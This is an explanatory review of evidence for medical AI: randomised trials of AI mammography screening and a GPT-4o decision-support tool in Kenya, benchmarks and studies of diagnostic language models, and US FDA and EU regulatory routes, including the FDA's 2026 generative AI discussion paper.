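The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomised individual women in Sweden's national screening programme. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that 105,934 women were assigned between April 2021 and December 2022 to either AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software, Transpara, sent low-risk and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. The software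 also supported the radiologists' decisions.

| | With AI | Usual double reading | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%.

The higher detection rate does not by itself show that patients benefit, because some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. Finding these cancers is called overdiagnosis, and it may lead women to have unnecessary surgery.

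An interval cancer is one that screening didn't find and that is diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports that these make up about 30% of cancers in screened women and are aggressive, with a relatively poor prognosis. Detecting dangerous cancers earlier should reduce the number of interval cancers, but detecting harmless ones should not.

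The rise in sensitivity is weaker evidence than it seems, because sensitivity is the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening found. If every extra cancer had been harmless and the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78%.

The MASAI trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than double reading. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, and AI-supported screening passed narrowly because the confidence interval rules out an increase of more than 18%. Although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%, the trial did not establish this, since the true effect could range from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. To detect a 12% reduction reliably,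 a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group, about 11 times as many as MASAI had.

The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 versus 89) and fewer larger or more advanced ones (38 versus 48). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only as descriptive results.

With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The rest of the additional cancers might otherwise have been found at a later screening, or never. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That is plausible, but slow-growing cancers can also be small and invasive. The next screening rounds would help settle the question, because fewer cancers should turn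 up in the AI group if AI had found them early.

MASAI is good evidence that a programme like Sweden's can cut its reading work by nearly half without a large rise in missed cancers, though it did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

### AI Consult in Kenya

At Penda Health, clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most patients without a doctor. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes how one officer, Njeri, heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credits AI Consult with helping her catch a heart defect she would have missed. A single case can't show how often the tool helps or misleads clinicians, so researchers ran a randomised trial.

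*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 103 officers at 16 clinics. The officers saw 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025. For half the officers, GPT-4o read their notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis.

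Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common with the tool.

| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 0.77 | 0.55–1.08 |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.77 | 0.30–1.94 |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 | 1.28–2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan | 1.71 | 1.25–2.34 |
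| Comprehensive notes | 1.68 | 1.24–2.27 |
| Correct antibiotic use | 0.86 | 0.48–1.55 |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds ratio favours the tool, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 585 control patients and 90 with the tool, while another had 401 control patients and 1,088 with the tool. Suppose treatment fails for 4% of control patients and 3% of patients with the tool at a busy clinic, and for 2% and 1% at a quiet one. If the busy clinic has 1,000 patients with the tool and 200 without, and the quiet clinic has the reverse, the overall failure rate is 2.7% with the tool and 2.3% without, even though the tool did better at both clinics.

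The adjusted result is therefore the better guide, but it is still uncertain, ranging from 13 fewer failures to 1 more per 1,000 patients. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the tool group and 29 in the control group, which could matter because there were only 196 failures in total.

The improvement in the notes is statistically much clearer. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* treats it as better decision-making. But the experts judged what the officers had written, and the software let officers copy its suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the decisions. Antibiotic use, a more direct measure of the care patients received, did not clearly change among those with fever. Average spending on antibiotics did fall by 15 US cents per patient,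 more than the 4 cents the language model cost.

Officers also often ignored the tool's most serious warnings. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officers' response was justified in only 28.4% of cases, so getting officers to act on good advice might help patients more than improving the advice.

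Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their summary, but caution elsewhere that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms. That caution matters because the interval for death or hospital admission includes an almost twofold increase in the odds. The clinics already had regular audits and feedback, so the tool might help more where supervision is weaker.

### Why outcomes are hard to change

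Most patients at these clinics get better whatever the officer does, and a useful warning affects the outcome only if the officer corrects the mistake and the mistake would have led to treatment failure. In a hypothetical 1,000 visits, officers make a serious mistake in 50. The tool flags 40 of the mistakes, and officers correct eight of those. If two of the eight would have led to treatment failure, the tool lowers the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.8%.

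To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂, a trial needs roughly this many patients in each group:

n = 7.85 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%, this gives about 73,000. The table also shows the effect of clustering, with 90 patients per officer and the design effect of 1.5 that Agweyu and colleagues assumed.

| Fall in treatment failure | Patients per group | With clustering | Officers per group |
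|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 | 39 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 | 180 |
| 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,000 | 110,000 | 1,220 |

The Kenyan trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failure, which was optimistic for a tool that only gives advice. Solving this problem would have required more officers, not just a longer trial, because under the same assumptions 50 officers in each group can never provide more information than about 8,900 independent patients, however many patients they see.

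Researchers can also enrol patients at higher risk. Detecting a one-tenth relative reduction in risk, from 10% to 9%, takes about 13,500 patients per group before adjusting for clustering. But the result applies only to patients at that level of risk.

Trials can also measure something more common that usually precedes harm. In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A trial can detect a change that large with a few hundred patients. But most of the gain came from adenomas under 10 mm, and the trial didn't measure whether fewer people got bowel cancer.

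### How many devices have outcome trials

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. The search found registered prospective trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%), and for only three (0.2%) did it find trials whose main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. In radiology, it found registered trials for three of 1,059 devices. Of the 34 trials, 28 measured accuracy or another indirect outcome, and 25 had no more than 500 participants.

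These counts are probably too low. The researchers collected trial numbers from the FDA's online summaries, which manufacturers usually write before their devices go on sale, so later trials can be missing. They also searched a database of medical papers by device and manufacturer name, but a paper's abstract may mention neither.

MASAI seems to have been missed in this way. Transpara is authorised in the US, and the trial is on the registry that Abulibdeh and colleagues used. Their introduction cites an early MASAI paper, but their table lists no trials held in a single country outside the US. The abstract with the final MASAI results refers to the software only as "AI".

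Other counts also suggest that more devices have prospective evidence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the FDA summaries of 691 devices authorised by 2023 and found prospectively collected data reported for 49 and randomised trials for six. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found a formal clinical trial reported for 8.6% of devices. Neither count required a registered trial, so the figures aren't directly comparable with counts that did.

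The main finding holds despite the undercount. Even if Abulibdeh and colleagues had missed nine in ten of the outcome trials, the true figure would be 30 devices, or about 2%. But their search can't show that the other devices weren't tested, so their title overstates the result by saying that only three were "actually tested". An outcome trial may also make little sense for the non-diagnostic software on the FDA's list.

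### Whether every device needs an outcome trial

Abulibdeh and colleagues want manufacturers to run trials with at least 2,000 patients after a device goes on sale, measuring outcomes that matter to patients. They argue that new drugs must meet a similar standard, and that insurers should pay only for AI tools that have shown a benefit. *AI as an intervention* also says developers should aim to improve patients' outcomes from the start, but it acknowledges that randomised trials are expensive and recommends silent trials to help choose which models to test.

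A fixed minimum of 2,000 patients would suit only some devices. With 1,000 patients in each group, a trial could reliably detect a fall in deaths from 20% to 15%, which might be enough for a tool for severe sepsis. In clinics like those in Kenya, a trial of that size could reliably detect a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% only if the rate dropped to about 0.6% or lower. Many useful tools would fail to show a benefit, and companies would have paid for trials that were unlikely to detect one.

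Software also changes quickly. The Kenyan results appeared in June 2026 but tested a model released in May 2025, and Agweyu and colleagues describe them as a benchmark for their time rather than a fixed estimate. If every update needed a new outcome trial, patients might wait years for improvements. But a manufacturer shouldn't be able to avoid a trial by updating its product often.

Sometimes other evidence can replace an outcome trial. If earlier trials have shown that treating a disease helps, and the software finds the same patients as the existing test, it may be enough to show that the software is accurate and that patients get treated. IDx-DR is a reasonable candidate for this approach because diabetic retinopathy has established treatments. The argument is weaker when software finds milder disease than the existing test, because those patients may benefit less from treatment, or not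 at all.

Whether a device needs an outcome trial should probably depend on what it changes. Software should have an outcome trial if it replaces a radiologist, leads to treatment for people who wouldn't otherwise get it, or is claimed to save lives. Software that measures the size of a tumour for a radiologist to check usually shouldn't need one.

For devices in between, hospitals could learn much more from introducing them than they usually do. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends randomising where feasible and using other methods to estimate causal effects where it isn't. A network with 60 clinics can rarely train all its staff in one week, so it could choose at random which clinics start first. The clinics still waiting would serve as the control group, and this would cost little more than an ordinary introduction.

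## Testing language models that give diagnoses

A language model will answer almost any question that a clinician or patient types, so it is much harder to test than software that examines one kind of image for one disease. Researchers have tested language models with exam questions, graded conversations, simulated cases, old hospital records and real patients, but a model that does well on one of these tests often doesn't do well on another.

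### What breaks the earlier tests

IDx-DR, the eye-screening system described earlier, reads only eye photographs and returns one of three results, so investigators can easily count its errors. By contrast, generative AI, which produces text or other content, accepts open-ended requests, performs many tasks and can respond differently to similar inputs, according to HLTH's *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026).

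Someone has to grade open-ended answers. If a patient has a heart valve infection caused by a particular bacterium and the model writes "infected heart valve", the grader has to decide whether that is close enough. If the model lists five possible diagnoses, its score depends on whether the right one has to come first.

Testing a model once on each case is not enough, because its answers can vary between runs. A model that is right in 90% of runs might always be right about 90% of the cases and always wrong about the rest, or it might have a 90% chance of being right each time on every case. Testers can tell which is true only by repeating the questions. Asking five times and taking the most common answer would raise accuracy to about 99% in the second situation but wouldn't help in the first.

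The more diseases a model can diagnose, the more patients are needed to test it. Measuring sensitivity to within 3 percentage points takes about 385 patients with the disease, as calculated earlier. For a model that might diagnose any of 100 diseases, the total is about 38,500 patients, and measuring sensitivity in subgroups would take more.

Many companies build their products on another supplier's foundation model. The supplier can change that model, and a test result applies only to the version tested. Katten's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach for generative AI* (2026) notes that monitoring may have to cover the foundation model as well as the company's own product.

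### Examination questions

The easiest test to run uses multiple-choice questions and measures the share the model answers correctly. An early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score on the US medical licensing exam in 2023, according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026).

The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* gives more recent scores on 600 difficult questions about medicines. Primary care doctors got 48.3% right from memory and 61.3% with reference books. GPT-5.4 with web search got 72.7%, and Google DeepMind's AI co-clinician, a system meant to work under a doctor's supervision, got 73.3%. The two systems differ by about four questions, which is too few to rank them. When the questions were open-ended, GPT-5.4 scored 90.9% for quality and the co-clinician scored 95.0%.

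Small changes to a question can lower a model's score considerably. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct option in 68 exam questions with "None of the other answers". The accuracy of six models fell by about 9 to 38 percentage points, and models trained to reason step by step lost the least. The altered questions are harder for people too, since they have to rule out every other option, so part of the fall may not reflect a fault in the models. But the larger falls suggest that some models had relied on recognising a familiar answer.

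Removing the image is an even simpler check. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models questions about medical images with and without the images. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), GPT-5's score fell only from about 81% to about 68% without the images, although guessing would have given 20%. The text may have contained enough clues, or the model may have seen the questions during training. Either way, the 81% is poor evidence that GPT-5 can read scans.

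### Graded conversations

A patient's question rarely comes with five options. HealthBench (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, uses 5,000 conversations about health instead. For each one, physicians wrote a rubric, a list of things a good or bad answer might contain, with points for each. Another language model checks the answer against the list, and

score = points earned / total positive points available

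Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance, 6 for asking about other symptoms and 4 for plain language, and takes off 8 for recommending an unsuitable drug. An answer that earns all 20 points but also recommends the drug scores (20 − 8) / 20, or 60%. An answer that only tells the patient to call an ambulance scores 50%, although it is probably safer. As with the points profiles discussed earlier, points gained elsewhere can outweigh a dangerous error, so testers should report dangerous errors separately.

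OpenAI's o3 scored 60% on HealthBench in May 2025, compared with 32% for the older GPT-4o. HealthBench also reports the lowest score among several answers to the same question, which matters more than the average if a single bad answer could hurt someone.

Google DeepMind's team tested for harm more directly by adapting NOHARM, a framework that counts both harmful advice and harmful omissions. The Decoder reports that the AI co-clinician made one critical error in 98 realistic primary care queries. With so few queries, the true rate could be more than 5%. In blind comparisons, doctors preferred the co-clinician's answer in 63 cases and GPT-5.4's in 30, though both answers in a comparison could still be wrong.

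### Solving a case step by step

Exam questions and most written cases give the model all the relevant facts at once, whereas a doctor has to find them. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, built a test in which the model has to do this too. The team, from Microsoft, converted 304 difficult cases published in the NEJM into simulated encounters, which work as follows:

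1. The doctor or AI reads two or three sentences about the patient.
2. They ask questions or order specific tests. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only what they asked for.
3. When they are ready, they commit to one diagnosis.
4. Another language model, the judge, scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, because treatment would be largely the same.
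5. The software adds up the price of the tests, plus $300 for each visit to a physician.

If someone orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the gatekeeper generates a plausible result. It originally returned "not available", but this revealed which tests were irrelevant to the diagnosis. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, flagged eight, and concluded that none had revealed the diagnosis. They also checked the judge's grading of 112 diagnoses and disagreed with five of the grades, usually because they were too strict.

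Microsoft's own system for this test is the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). It makes one language model play five roles, including a doctor who ranks the possible diagnoses, one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who objects to expensive tests. The roles debate before each step.

The 2025 preprint reported 85.5% accuracy for MAI-DxO at its most accurate setting and 20% for experienced generalist physicians. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy objected in *AI vs doctors* (2025) that the 21 physicians had no access to the textbooks and colleagues doctors normally consult. The objection was strong because these generalists had to solve rare cases from memory.

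IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that physicians in the peer-reviewed version of the study, which *Science* published in October 2026, could consult reference materials, unlike in the earlier version. They solved 36.1% of the cases, and MAI-DxO solved 83.2%. However, the physicians still worked alone, and UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that cases this hard usually go to specialists or teams, which the study did not include. The result supports the claim that MAI-DxO beats a lone generalist on rare cases, but doesn't show that it beats the doctors who would normally handle them.

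Much of the accuracy also comes from the underlying model. The table combines figures from UA.News and Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*.

| Model | NEJM cases solved alone | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 79% | 83% |

GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5 but did worse on its own, perhaps partly because the models received short instructions. The result is still a good reason to rerun the tests whenever a supplier replaces a model, even if the new one is better at most things.

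The study also used 325 hospital admissions through the emergency department from a public research database. MAI-DxO diagnosed 80.3% of them correctly, and the physicians 46.8%. In these cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without the five roles.

Microsoft says that MAI-DxO's tests cost between a third and a half as much as those the physicians ordered. These figures are based on list prices in a simulation and don't measure savings at a hospital. The cost also depends on how the developer sets up the system. In the preprint, physicians spent an average of $2,963 per case. MAI-DxO cost $2,397 per case at a setting where it solved 80% of the cases, and $7,184 at the setting where it solved 85.5%.

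A more basic limitation is that every published case ends in an interesting diagnosis. The test leaves out patients with minor complaints, such as an ordinary headache, so it can't measure how often a system would wrongly diagnose a healthy person with a rare disease, which matters most in primary care.

### Real emergency records

Hospital records are messier than published cases, and private records can't have been in a model's training data. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) used records from 76 randomly selected patients in the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. OpenAI's o1 and two physicians each read the text available at three points in a patient's stay and listed up to five diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them. The table shows how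 often a list contained the right diagnosis or something very close.

| Point in the stay | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| Assessment by an emergency doctor | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 82% | 79% | 70% |

o1 was right about nine more patients than the better physician at triage, and two more at admission. The blinding seems to have worked, since the two scorers answered "can't tell" 84% and 94% of the time when asked to guess the source. In KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026), Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, says the main conclusion is that the model works with the messy data of an emergency department.

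That headline misdescribes the two physicians, who were specialists in internal medicine, not emergency doctors. Two physicians are also too few to show how o1 compares with physicians in general. All 76 patients were eventually admitted, so the result doesn't cover the many people whom emergency doctors send home.

Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions are often about how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, so finding the diagnosis isn't the main task at triage. In eWeek's *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, Brodeur adds that a model might name the right diagnosis and still suggest unnecessary tests that could harm the patient. Both o1 and the physicians worked only from text, while the doctors on duty could see how ill the patient looked.

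The rest of the study used written cases and an earlier version of the model, o1-preview. It included the correct diagnosis in its list for 78.3% of 143 NEJM cases. These cases are public and may have been in the model's training data, so the researchers compared those published before and after that data ended. The model's list included the correct diagnosis for 79.8% of the older cases and 73.5% of the newer ones, which they report is not a significant difference. But the percentages imply only about 34 newer cases, so the data are also compatible with a 20-point advantage from having seen the older ones.

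The paper's claim that the model outperformed physicians in all experiments is too strong. On six unpublished cases, the model scored about 20 points higher than physicians with conventional resources, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from slightly below zero to 41. The model also wasn't significantly better than physicians at listing the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which matter most for safety.

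OpenAI released o1 in 2024 and had replaced it well before the paper appeared in April 2026. Brodeur and colleagues expect newer models to do at least as well, which is likely, but the GPT-5.5 result shows why someone should test them.

### Simulated and real patients

A model that interviews patients has to get the facts from people who may leave out important ones. Google DeepMind tested its AI co-clinician in 120 video consultations, with ten doctors acting as patients in 20 invented scenarios. According to The Decoder, the system corrected one patient's inhaler technique and guided others through a shoulder examination. Experienced doctors did better than the system overall, particularly at noticing warning signs and conducting physical examinations. The doctors playing patients probably described symptoms more clearly than most real patients would.

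Between April and November 2025, Google tested a different system, AMIE, with real patients at a primary care clinic of the Boston hospital that supplied the emergency records. Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026) describes the study, in which 98 adults typed their symptoms to AMIE up to five days before an appointment. A doctor watched every conversation live and could stop it. None did, but the doctors noted one invented statement and had to clarify something in five conversations, as TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* also reports. With so few conversations, the true rate of stops could still be about 3%. The clinic had also already excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and psychiatric problems.

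AMIE's first suggestion matched the final diagnosis in 56% of cases, and one of its first seven suggestions matched in 90%. These figures may be slightly too high because, in at least 44 cases, the clinician had read AMIE's report before seeing the patient, which could have influenced the final diagnosis. Physicians' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's, although AMIE had no access to the medical record and couldn't examine patients.

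The study checked safety and acceptability. Unlike the Kenyan trial described earlier, it did not measure whether patients got better. The emergency records in the o1 study, the AMIE patients and the public database that Microsoft used also all come from one place, Beth Israel Deaconess, where Microsoft plans its first hospital study. There is little evidence about how these systems would perform at hospitals with different patients or briefer notes.

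### People using a chatbot on their own

Many people ask a chatbot about their symptoms with no clinician involved. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some were randomly assigned GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would.

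The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. The models alone chose the right level of care, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a GP, in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%.

The transcripts show that people often left out important symptoms, so the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds of the conversations. Even when a chatbot did mention one, people often failed to pick it out from the other conditions mentioned. Doctors can also fail to benefit from a chatbot's good advice, as described earlier, but they know which symptoms to report.

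The models in this study were old by 2026, and the participants were only imagining that they were ill. A newer system might get people to describe more of their symptoms. AMIE's results suggest this is possible, because it was designed to take a medical history and its list of diagnoses usually included the right one. But a longer or better list doesn't help people who can't tell which diagnosis to take seriously.

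Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model. Neither these simulations nor exam-style tests predicted how badly real people would do. A company that wants to sell a chatbot to the public should therefore test it with members of the public, and score their decisions rather than the chatbot's answers.

### The FDA's discussion paper

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might evaluate medical devices that use generative AI. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy, according to the agency's page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA asks for comments by 19 October 2026. Lenz counts 26 questions in the paper (*Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years (*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated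 Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. That can be true only of the US, because Prof. Valmed, the diagnostic aid in the ALLIANCE trial described earlier, can be sold in the EU.

The paper rates risk on two scales. The first is how independently the software acts. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists the steps as information that doesn't direct the user, information that directs an action, actions under supervision, and fully autonomous actions. The second is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause. Explaining what potassium does in the body would be low on both scales. Telling a patient to stop taking a heart drug would be higher on both, and changing an insulin dose automatically would be near the top.

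A company's description of its product may not determine the product's regulatory category. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* advises companies to check whether their software's output might count as directing an action, even if they market the software as purely informational. This matters for chatbots because the same chatbot can define a term in one message and tell someone not to go to hospital in the next.

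The FDA is considering a two-part evaluation before sale. In benchmarking, the developer would test the software on a set of basic competencies without involving patients. In clinical confirmation, the developer would check how it performs in clinical use. The agency says this approach is inspired "at a high level" by how clinicians are evaluated and credentialed, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Two studies that the FDA cites go further, arguing that current device rules can't deal with generative AI and proposing licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

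The amount of evidence required would depend on the risk, but Covington notes that the paper doesn't say how much each level of risk requires. It also doesn't say which chatbots count as medical devices. The second gap may be the most important for the public, since a general chatbot that falls outside the rules would need no evaluation.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if the company monitors the product closely afterwards. That might work in a hospital, where staff can later find out what was wrong with a patient. It would be much riskier for a chatbot that people use at home, because the company would rarely find out if someone having a heart attack followed the chatbot's advice to go to bed.

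### How far the comparison with a doctor goes

The comparison with credentialing is useful because testers can't cover every case a doctor or a language model might be given. Medicine tests a sample of a doctor's knowledge, then lets the doctor practise under supervision before working alone. The same order seems right for language models, because benchmarking is cheap and can screen out poor models before they reach patients.

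We can infer more from a person's exam result than from a model's. Someone who passes a medical exam can almost certainly see the X-ray in the question and hold a conversation with a patient, so exam boards don't need to test these abilities in every question. A model with a high score may lack them. GPT-5 answered two thirds of its image questions without the images, and models that named the right condition in 95% of scenarios were little use to the people who consulted them. Clinical confirmation therefore has to establish far more about a model than supervised practice does about a doctor who has passed the same exam.

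If two doctors each miss 10% of cases independently, a patient who has the disease and sees both has a 1% chance that both will miss it. With a model that misses 10% of cases, asking twice may leave the risk close to 10%, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. A model used in 1,000 clinics can make the same mistake in all of them. Digital Health Insights says the paper proposes comparing models with the average clinician, but matching that clinician may not be a high enough standard for a system used so widely. The choice of clinician also matters, because the gap between generalists and MAI-DxO would presumably shrink if specialists took the test.

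A doctor's licence also belongs to one person, whereas a supplier can replace a model overnight. The FDA would hold the device's manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished product. It asks whether contracts or technical controls could help manufacturers detect changes to a supplier's model, and suggests that suppliers could voluntarily file information about their models with the agency. This could save each manufacturer from describing the same model again, but manufacturers would still have to rerun their tests after a model change to find out whether their products give the right diagnoses.

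A model is easier to test thoroughly than a doctor. Before a model is used with patients, testers can give it 10,000 cases in a week, have it answer each one five times, and then repeat them with the image removed or the patient's age changed. No doctor could be tested this way, so regulators could reasonably require a model to pass a much tougher exam than any doctor has to.

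## What regulators require and how updates are controlled

Suppose a company has built software that marks possible lung nodules on adults' chest X-rays for a radiologist to check. To sell it in the United States, the company needs permission from the FDA. In the European Union, it needs a certificate from an independent inspection body, and from August 2028 it may also have to comply with the AI Act. The company needs a way to improve the software without repeating the whole process each time.

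### Three routes to the US market

The company would probably apply for clearance through the FDA's 510(k) procedure. It has to show that its software is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on the market, called a predicate. Both must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not make the new device less safe or effective, or raise different safety questions. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Response HHS Health Sector AI RFI* (2026) says that most AI devices so far have used this route, which often requires no clinical trials. For software that marks nodules, however, the FDA wants evidence that it helps radiologists, which a reader study on old X-rays can provide.

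If a device has no suitable predicate and its risk is low or moderate, the company can use the De Novo route, as the maker of IDx-DR did. The company proposes tests and safeguards to control the risks, and supplies evidence, sometimes from a clinical trial, that they work for its device. If the FDA agrees, it requires them for every device of that type, and later companies can use the first device as a predicate.

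High-risk devices need premarket approval. The company has to give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, normally with clinical studies, and can't rely on equivalence to another product. Nodule markers needed this approval until 2020, when the FDA decided that specific requirements, including evidence that they improve image reading, could control their risks.

A 510(k) comparison with an older device is only as good as the evidence for that device. The reader study reduces this problem for nodule markers but doesn't show whether finding more nodules helps patients.

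### Decision support outside US device law

In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the exemption has four criteria. In outline, the software must:

- not analyse medical images, or signals such as ECGs
- display or analyse medical information, such as patient records or published guidelines
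- support a health professional's decisions, not a patient's
- let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software

The nodule software fails the first criterion, even if it explains its marks well. But a program could meet all four criteria if it read the radiologist's written report of an 8 mm nodule and suggested when to repeat the scan, with the guideline attached.

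The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria in January 2026. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency will no longer enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) says the agency's existing policies still apply to software that counts as a device, including software for patients and caregivers.

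Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call it unusual in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA made changes this large without asking for public comment. The next day, the agency withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. Goodman and Morgan (2026) argue in *After FDA’s pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* that research now has to keep up with deployment.

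The Bipartisan Policy Center notes that some companies design their products to avoid explicit medical claims and so stay outside the FDA's jurisdiction. In the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026), law professor Glenn Cohen says that federal regulators never review the vast majority of medical AI. The FDA's list of authorised devices therefore leaves out much of the software that influences diagnoses.

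### The EU device certificate

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in health, and class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. The nodule software could plausibly be IIb, because a missed cancer may grow before anyone finds it, though a cautious assessor might argue for III.

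The company then writes a clinical evaluation, which must show that nodules on an X-ray are a meaningful sign of disease, that the software detects them accurately, and that its output is useful for the intended patients. The evidence can come from published studies, the company's own studies, or data on an equivalent device if the company can show close technical and clinical similarity.

For devices in class IIa and above, a notified body checks the company's quality management and technical files. Notified bodies are independent organisations, often private companies, appointed by national authorities. No central EU agency approves the device. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts up to five years and inspects the company regularly during that time.

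### What the AI Act adds, and when

The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by a notified body. This includes the nodule software.

| AI Act duty | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative X-rays, with as few errors as possible, and check them for bias |
| Documentation | Keep an up-to-date technical file and have the software log its operation |
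| Transparency | Give hospitals instructions that cover accuracy, limits and known risks |
| Human oversight | Let radiologists understand the software's limits, guard against automation bias, and override or stop it |
| Accuracy and robustness | Maintain suitable accuracy throughout the product's life, and protect it against errors and attacks |

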